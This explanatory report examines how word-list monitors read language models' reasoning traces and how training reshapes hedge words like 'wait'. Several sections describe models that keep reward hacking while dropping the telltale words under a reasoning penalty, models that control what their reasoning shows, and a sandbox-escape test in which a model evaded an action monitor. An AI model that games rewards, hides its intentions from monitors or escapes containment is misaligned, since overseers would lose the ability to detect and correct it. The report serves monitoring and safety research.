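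The same study measured how such errors affect a practical task. Reinforcement learning needs questions with known answers, and expert answers are expensive, so a developer would like to pay only for those to the questions a model is least sure about. The researchers had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, write one response to each of about 14,000 mathematics questions and ranked the questions by signs of uncertainty in the responses. They supplied correct answers for the most uncertain 29%, dropped the most certain 42%, and used the model's own majority answer for the rest. Then they trained the model on the questions they had kept and tested it.

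One ranking counted expressions such as "wait", "but", "alternatively" and "let me check". Another used attention, the weights that determine how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token when it produces a new one. If the model keeps drawing on one token as it produces later text, attention to that token peaks. The researchers counted these peaks, using only attention from tokens 20 to 100 positions later to exclude links within a phrase.

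| Ranking method | Mathematics accuracy | General reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.4% | 61.2% |
| Length of response | 47.2% | 59.7% |
| Marker count | 47.6% | 63.4% |
| Attention peaks | 49.5% | 64.9% |
| None (correct answers for all questions) | 49.2% | 64.3% |

The attention method beat the marker count on all nine benchmarks. The count still evidently captures some useful information, despite the irrelevant uses of "but". It achieved about 40% of the attention method's gain over random selection in mathematics and about 60% in general reasoning, where it also did better than five established uncertainty measures, including two based on token probabilities.

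The averages come without margins of error, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of a one- or two-point gap. The test also measures how well each ranking selects training questions, which is only indirect evidence of how well it detects doubt in a single trace.

### Before and after the answer is settled

A hedge should matter most while the model could still change its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which that stops. They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer and the model's confidence. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest single rise in confidence:

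boundary = the sentence i for which p(i) − p(i − 1) is largest

Here p(i) is the model's confidence when it has to answer after sentence i. If confidence after five successive sentences is 10%, 12%, 15%, 91% and 93%, the fourth sentence is the boundary.

Every trace has a largest rise, so the definition alone doesn't show that models settle suddenly. The size of that rise is better evidence. In traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence stayed high afterwards.

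Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The point in the trace where a model settled on its answer depended mainly on the model. Gemma often settled after only 13–23% of its trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

To check that the text before the boundary matters more, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the rest of the trace, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95% of runs. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text therefore has some effect on the answer, although false numbers can mislead a model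 even where the original numbers added nothing.

Yet the wording hardly changed at the boundary. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common markers both before and after it, and no marker's frequency shifted consistently in the same direction in all three models. "Let's" was somewhat more common before the boundary in Gemma and gpt-oss-20b, but not in Qwen.

For this comparison, Scalena and colleagues counted a sentence only if a marker was among its first three words. They reasoned that "wait" or "actually" suggests reconsideration when it opens a new step, but in the middle of a sentence it may just be part of the mathematics or grammar. The rule correctly excludes "x is positive but less than 1", where "but" is the fourth word. However, it would wrongly count "All but one of the roots are real" and miss "That can't be right, wait."

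If markers appear at about the same rate before and after a model settles on an answer, roughly four-fifths of Gemma's markers come after that point, compared with a third to just over half of gpt-oss-20b's. A monitor that counts words over whole traces would then mostly measure how Gemma writes after it has settled on an answer.

This is consistent with the finding that traces without hedges are usually right. Scalena and colleagues tracked each model's own final answer, which could be wrong, and late hedges may still be more common when that answer is wrong. But a late "wait" is poor evidence that the model is about to change its answer. Models do change their answers earlier in a trace. gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces were more than twice as long when they contained at least one confident guess that the model later abandoned.

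The study left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces in which reasoning added little confidence, so the boundary may fall elsewhere on easy questions. Forcing an answer may also make a model commit to something it would later have reconsidered. A monitor with access only to the text can't locate the boundary, because cutting a trace after every sentence requires generating a new answer each time, and the quicker method that Scalena and colleagues developed uses the model's internal states. The operator of a lexical monitor can still record how far into the trace each match occurs, but the halfway point may not mean the same thing for two models.

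### How training supplies and reshapes "wait"

Kou and colleagues compared 120 models and followed several of them through checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. They gave the models MATH-500 problems and measured how often "wait" appeared, in any spelling, per 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3, an open model whose checkpoints are public from the earliest stage, provides the clearest history. After pretraining on general text, it wrote "wait" only 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 4.03 after the next stage, mid-training, which included reasoning traces in its data. Reinforcement learning came later, so it can't have introduced the word.

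What happened to the word afterwards depended on the training recipe:

| Model and later training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning directly from the base model | 5.1 → 12.7 | 52% → 85% |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning after training on worked examples | 3.9 → 4.5 | 90% → 91% |
| MiMo-7B, reinforcement learning directly from the base model | 5.0 → 6.6 | 66% → 76% |
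| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taught "wait" from 512 traces, then reinforcement learning | 7.5 → 0 | 41% → 78% |

Accuracy rose in every row, whether "wait" multiplied, barely changed or disappeared. The starting model alone doesn't explain these differences. When Kou and colleagues applied their own recipe to the OLMo-3 base model, the rate of "wait" fell by about a fifth.

The rate also depends on how someone runs the model. The final OLMo-3 checkpoint in the first row wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens at a lower temperature, which makes each token choice less random. It used the word 17.1 times per 1,000 tokens on school mathematics problems but only 0.22 times on MMLU-Pro, whose standard prompt includes worked examples. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, a model trained on reasoning traces, opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" and rarely writes "wait". These differences support making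 a separate list for each model, as SELFDOUBT does.

A higher rate doesn't by itself make the word better or worse evidence. To test that, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and checked whether a marker appeared within two sentences. The hit rate H is the share of continuations with a marker after an error, and the false-alarm rate F is the share with one after correct steps. They summarized the two rates with standard measures from signal detection theory:

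d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that the marker is equally common after errors and correct steps, and a higher d′ means that it separates them better. A lower c means that the model writes the marker more readily in both cases. For "wait" in OLMo-3, before and after reinforcement learning directly from the base model, the results were:

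| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Kou and colleagues had predicted that "wait" would become less connected with errors as it became more common, but the connection grew stronger. How much this helps a monitor depends on the base rate of errors. If one step in ten contained an error, 21% of the steps followed by "wait" would be wrong before the training and 24% after it. The absence of "wait" would improve more as evidence, since the share of errors among steps without it would fall from 6.8% to 3.8%. The monitor would also raise about a third more alarms, even though the model made no more errors. An operator who had calibrated the monitor on the earlier checkpoint could easily mistake that increase for a decline in the model's reasoning.

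Reinforcement learning changed the signal much less in OLMo models that had first learned from worked examples. For any revision marker, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The test covers only arithmetic errors, and each series of checkpoints comes from a single training run, so the sizes of these changes may not apply to other models. Kou and colleagues advise calibrating any reading of a marker on the checkpoint to be monitored.

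### When a model judges the revisions

Because words are such uneven evidence, an alternative is to have a language model read each sentence and decide whether it revises an earlier step. Kou and colleagues compared two model judges with people. Annotators with PhD-level training labeled 60 sentences from OLMo-3 without knowing which checkpoint had written them, and settled each label by discussion. Their labels imply that the share of sentences containing a revision rose from 1.3% before reinforcement learning to 15.9% after it. One model judge found a similar rise, from 1.5% to 12.9%, but the other found a fall, from 26.0% to 12.9%.

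The first judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.64 (1 is perfect), which many researchers would accept. But the judge labeled far too many of the early model's sentences as revisions, which was enough to reverse the trend. Although sixty sentences are too few to measure the rates precisely, they show that one overall agreement figure can hide an error that affects only one version of a model. Anyone who uses a judge should therefore compare its labels with human labels separately for each version.

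### Matching rules and the errors they leave

Before anyone can interpret a match, a program has to decide what counts as one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, describe their rules in unusual detail. They had four models judge 2,939 personal conflicts that people had posted on a Reddit forum and explain each verdict. To measure how confident the explanations sounded, they subtracted hedges such as "perhaps" from confident words such as "clearly" and divided by length. They used three matching rules, each of which prevents some errors and leaves others:

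| Rule | What it achieves | An error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Match only at word boundaries | "May" does not match inside "maybe" | "You may leave" counts as a hedge, though it gives permission |
| Let a wildcard cover word endings | "Appear*" matches "appears" and "appeared" | It also matches "appearance" |
| Skip a match if "not", "no", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it | "Not clearly" does not count as confidence | "She did not apologize, possibly from shame" loses its hedge |

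Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their program treats all senses of a word alike and often misses multiword hedges, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but". It also counts words inside quotations, which were rare in the explanations but could matter more in traces that restate the question.

The negation rule works better for confident words than for hedges. "Not likely" still expresses a probability judgment, and "does not seem fair" is still tentative, but the rule drops both. Someone building a list for reasoning traces could apply the rule only to confident words, much as Loughran and McDonald apply theirs only to positive ones.

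Spelling and punctuation can also distort a comparison. During OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, the rate of "wait" more than doubled, but the share followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, as the model increasingly wrote things like "Wait no" and "Wait let me". A program that looked only for "wait" with a comma would have found little change, from about 4.4 matches per 1,000 tokens before training to 4.7 after. The model also wrote more chains such as "Wait, wait", which a simple count treats as two separate signs of doubt.

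Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's best safeguard was reading the matches. Before deciding whether to count "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, they sampled 200 uses of these words. About two-thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest described what it was reasonable for someone to feel. None was a true hedge, so they left the words out. The words appeared between 0.16 and 0.43 times per 100 words of explanation, while the largest change in confidence in the study was 0.082 per 100 words. If the words had stayed on the list, a modest change in how often models called something reasonable could have hidden that effect.

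Even a carefully matched count can rank models misleadingly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also collected 9,819 reasoning traces from three models and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate whether each trace seriously tested its own conclusion. Traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B had the most hedges, at 3.91 per 100 words, but only 14% of them seriously tested their conclusions, compared with 50% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini's ratings of quality agreed only moderately with people's (0.58), and the paper gives two very different figures for how often traces contain any checking (46% and 86%). The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, though the gap between these two models is large enough to take seriously.

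### Auditing a list for reasoning traces

The finance audit starts by ranking the matched words and reading them in context. For reasoning traces, the sample also has to cover variation by model, subject and position in the trace. Three models, four subjects and traces divided into thirds make 36 combinations, so ten random matches from each would give 360 matches per word.

People then read every match with a few sentences on either side and choose one of three labels: the model doubts its answer or a step, it revises an earlier step, or it does neither. They shouldn't know which model wrote the text or whether the answer was right, since either could influence their decision. Two people should label part of the sample independently, so the builder can see how often they disagree. At 15 seconds a match, checking 20 words would take one person about 30 hours, so it makes sense to start with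 the words that produce the most matches.

Each word's precision is the share of its matches that are correct. With 360 matches, the margin of error is at best about 5 percentage points overall and 9 points for a single model. Ten matches from one combination can reveal only gross failures, such as "but" never signaling a revision in mathematics.

A builder who checks the same number of matches from each subject also needs to weight the results by each subject's total matches. Suppose "but" has a precision of 10% in mathematics, where it produces 8,000 matches, and 60% in law, where it produces 2,000. The simple average is 35%, but only 20% of all the matches are correct. The builder would need the separate figures, not just the overall one, to decide to keep "but" for law and drop it for mathematics.

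People also need to label random sentences that contain no listed word, to find doubts and revisions that the list misses. The sample must be large when revisions are rare. At the 1.3% rate the annotators found in OLMo-3 before reinforcement learning, 1,000 random sentences would contain only about 13 revisions.

The operator should repeat the audit after every model update, especially if the new training penalized parts of the reasoning text. After a change to the prompt or temperature, the operator should at least recount how often each word appears. The test with inserted errors is a quick first check because it requires no labeling, but the operator must control the beginning of the trace, as developers and people who run open models can. If hit rates or false-alarm rates have changed, the operator should set a new alarm threshold before comparing the two versions.

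## How training changes what models write in their reasoning

Cao and colleagues found that managers used fewer listed words once programs began to count them. The closest equivalent for a language model is training that rewards or penalizes the text of its reasoning. Google accidentally did this in one training run, and the listed words became much rarer while the behavior they described did not.

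### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacks: the model gets a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It was a small run and not part of any production model. The figures compare the end of training with the beginning:

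| What Google measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | 61% lower |
| Features of solutions that are associated with reward hacking | 26% higher |
| Share of reward hacks that the model carried out silently | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are relative changes, and the 61% measures the drop in word counts, not in how many hacks the model used or openly discussed. The share of hacks it mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of hacks rose by 26% along with the associated features, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end. Openly mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 888 to about 801, while unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 459. A monitor that counted these terms would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

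In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer used in scoring, mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause, although two small runs can differ by chance.

The result agrees with an earlier controlled experiment at OpenAI. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and penalized it when a second language model judged that its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed the intention. The second model read the reasoning in context, so replacing a word list with a language model doesn't remove the problem.

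### Why the words go and the behavior stays

A common version of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average for the same task and reinforces those that score above it. Suppose a programming task earns 1 point if the code passes the tests, and the scoring program subtracts 0.6 points if the trace of a successful attempt contains a word from a list of shortcut terms. The model makes ten attempts, with an average reward of 0.32:

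| Kind of attempt | Number | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails the tests | 5 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Shortcut, with a listed word | 3 | 0.4 | +0.08 |
| Shortcut, without a listed word | 1 | 1 | +0.68 |
| Honest, passes the tests | 1 | 1 | +0.68 |

Training reinforces the silent shortcut as much as the honest success because both get the same score. It also reinforces the openly discussed shortcut slightly at first, but starts to discourage it once higher-scoring attempts become common enough to raise the average score above 0.4. Silent shortcuts can become more common this way as long as the model occasionally produces one, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone and doesn't know about the list.

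A penalty on the final output can have the same effect. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (CoT stands for chain of thought), researchers trained models in simple artificial environments and penalized a property only when it appeared in the output. When they penalized a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated in a certain way, the model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning too. This happened even when the penalized property was relevant to completing the task. A plausible explanation is that the same parameters produce the reasoning and the output, so a habit learned in one carries over to the other. The researchers suspected the same would happen in more realistic settings but had not tested this.

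Some accidental penalties have had no visible effect. OpenAI reports in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during reinforcement learning, despite a policy against doing so. Its analyses found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that OpenAI shared an early draft and changed it in response to the reviewers' most important criticisms. The contrast with Google's run suggests that the strength and type of the penalty matter, but the two companies used different models and measurements, so the safe level of penalty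 is still unknown.

### Wording that drifts when nobody scores it

Wording can also change when the reward depends only on the final answer. Any phrase that happens to be common in successful attempts becomes more common, whether or not it contributed to the success. For example, Kou and colleagues found that the rate of "wait" during OLMo-3's reinforcement learning rose to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens and then fell to 12.4 by the end, although training never penalized the word. If an operator had calibrated a monitor at the peak, the released model would have produced 27% fewer matches.

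Training can also introduce new vocabulary. Kou and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues showing that OpenAI's o3 developed hard-to-read terms, which became more frequent during reinforcement learning. A fixed word list can't count terms that emerged after it was written, and a person reading the trace may not understand them.

Drift of this kind can raise or lower a count, whereas a penalty on listed words lowers it. An operator who sees a count fall therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the model is behaving better, avoiding the words or writing in a new style.

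### Does ordinary reinforcement learning make reasoning less informative?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning that never scores the reasoning still makes it less useful to a monitor. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Guan, Wang and colleagues then built tests to track monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Some tests change a model's input and check whether a monitor can see the effect in the reasoning. Others check whether the monitor can identify how the model reached its answer, or a property of the result. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scales they examined.

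*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reasoning can become easier to monitor when models are trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It also found that these gains depend on the training data and are separate from gains in capability, so a developer can't assume that a model that reasons better will also reason more openly.

Much of the newer evidence concerns controllability, which is a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* introduced a test that puts models in a position close to that of a manager with a list of words to avoid. For example, a model might have to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled its reasoning in only 2.7% of cases, compared with 61.9% for its final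 outputs. Larger models scored higher, but models scored lower after more reinforcement learning. OpenAI presented the study in March 2026 in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. It treated the low scores as reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning will have difficulty hiding anything there.

Later results are less reassuring. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the test did not yet exist. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

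The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found, in its tests of new models before release, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

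Avoiding a forbidden word is harder in a long trace because a single use is enough for a word list to flag the whole trace. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of using a forbidden word in every 100 words it writes. It would get through a 500-word trace without using one about 95% of the time, but a 20,000-word trace only about 13% of the time. Word lists may therefore hold up better on long agentic tasks than on short questions, at least when a model is deliberately avoiding the listed words. A training penalty is different because it can make those words rare in the first place.

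The March study found that controllability fell with more reinforcement learning in the models it tested, while the November study found that such training can raise it. Both can be true if the effect depends on the training recipe, as it does for "wait". A model that can avoid a word on request may still write it freely when nobody asks, so controllability isn't a measure of informativeness. The AISI finding concerns models that received explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

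The evidence shows that the inability of early 2026 models to avoid particular words was a weakness of those models, and that developers can't count on it in later ones. It doesn't establish that ordinary reinforcement learning makes reasoning less informative in general.

Models can also leave less evidence because they need to write less. According to 凤凰网's report on the AISI study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. OpenAI found that this ability improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and with some changes in architecture, so it can grow without any pressure on the reasoning. A short trace with no hedges might therefore mean only that the model did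 the difficult part without writing it down.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, offer a way to check for this by having a language model rate a trace's legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). They found high monitorability in several leading models of 2025. But those models are now more than a year old, and the researchers say the method does not replace testing against deliberately evasive models.

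### Managers and models compared

The two kinds of adaptation produce similar-looking data, but they work differently:

| | Managers | Models in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what adapts | People who draft the report | Parameters that a training program adjusts |
| Feedback | Share prices, investors and advisers | A reward for each attempt |
| Speed | Years | A single training run |
| Knowledge of the list | Needed, or at least a good guess | Not needed |
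| Measured fall | 5% in finance-negative words, for one standard deviation more machine downloads | 61% in hacking-related terms |

The two figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because the finance figure is the average effect of a difference in readership and Google's is a before-and-after change under a direct penalty. Google's is unsurprisingly larger, since a training program can compare several attempts at the same task within minutes, using the exact reward each one received. A manager gets only a few signals a year, and they are noisy because many things besides wording move a share price.

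Managers also have reasons to limit how much they adapt their wording to machine readers, and they adapted less in industries with a high risk of lawsuits. In training, a model is penalized for leaving out a word only if the omission makes it fail the task or the developer adds a penalty to the reward. Goodhart's law applies to both managers and models, but legal risk slows its effect only among managers.

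Finance is also a poor guide to whether keeping a word list secret helps. Hiding the list from managers may delay their response, but hiding it from a model does nothing if the training reward depends on the list, because the model can learn from the reward which words to avoid. Publishing the list does little harm during training if no reward depends on it. A model trained on text about the list might still avoid the words without being rewarded for it, and controllability matters in that case.

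It therefore matters a lot whether a developer reads traces after training or rewards the model on them. Scoring a finished model's traces doesn't change its parameters, so the model will keep writing the same way. Investors can't keep their reactions from influencing later reports, because the managers who write them can see how the market received earlier ones.

The separation between monitoring and training can fail in less obvious ways. A developer may train ten versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms, or remove flagged traces from the data used to train the next model. Either choice selects for traces that don't contain the listed words. Choosing one version out of ten has a much weaker effect than thousands of training updates, but the effect would accumulate if the developer did this for every release.

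### Safeguards and how far researchers have tested them

The obvious precaution, which Google's comparison run supports, is to keep the monitor's score out of training. A policy alone is not enough. OpenAI had already released the affected models when a new automated system found that it had violated its own policy. A developer needs a similar check on every training run, covering any reward that takes the reasoning as input. Even that would not prevent a penalty on the output from affecting the reasoning.

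A developer can also hold back some of the words. With a list of 40 shortcut terms, for example, the developer could pick 20 at random for everyday monitoring and keep the other 20 for occasional audits, hidden from anyone who makes training decisions. If matches for the first group fall by 60% and those for the second by 10%, the model is probably avoiding the monitored words. Cao and colleagues' comparison is weaker because the finance and Harvard lists cover different subjects. A random split largely avoids that problem.

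However, the audit can't distinguish a model that has stopped taking shortcuts from one that a penalty has taught to stop discussing them altogether, because both groups of words would become less frequent in either case. No published study seems to have tested held-back words on reasoning traces, so their value is unproven.

To tell those two possibilities apart, someone has to check what the model did. Google could calculate the share of silent hacks only because it could identify hacks whether or not the model mentioned them. Other developers can do the same with tasks that contain a known shortcut and leave evidence in the code or files when a model takes it. A sample of 200 identified hacks is enough to distinguish a silent share of 36% from one of 11%, since the margin of error around 36% is about 7 percentage points. The developer should repeat the test after each stage of training,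 because an average over all stages could hide the change.

Checking actions is harder in real use, where nobody has planted the shortcut. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, which is broader than its reasoning. AISI also tested monitors that saw only the actions of models trying to break out of a simulated isolated environment. 凤凰网 reports that in the environment with the weakest protections, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures leave out the 64% of test runs in which the model refused, and AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Because action monitors also miss some escapes, a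 developer who stops reading reasoning traces loses evidence that would be difficult to replace.

A newer proposal is to train models to reason more informatively. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces that have high mutual information with the model's output, which means that reading the trace makes the output much easier to predict:

mutual information = H(output) − H(output | trace)

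H is uncertainty in bits, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace. Suppose a model takes a shortcut half the time. Without the trace, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will. If the trace always lets the reader predict this with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the trace supplies about 0.53 bits. A trace that never mentions shortcuts and gives no other clue supplies 0 bits.

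The reward needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad behavior, so it avoids the kind of penalty that caused the trouble in Google's run. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through compression, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. The reward improved monitoring in all three. It also improved predictions of unsafe responses in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

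*Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor, and whether they are compatible with short reasoning. The reward also doesn't favor the words on an existing list, so a model could become more informative by describing its shortcuts in new terms. The operator would then have to rebuild the list from the new traces.
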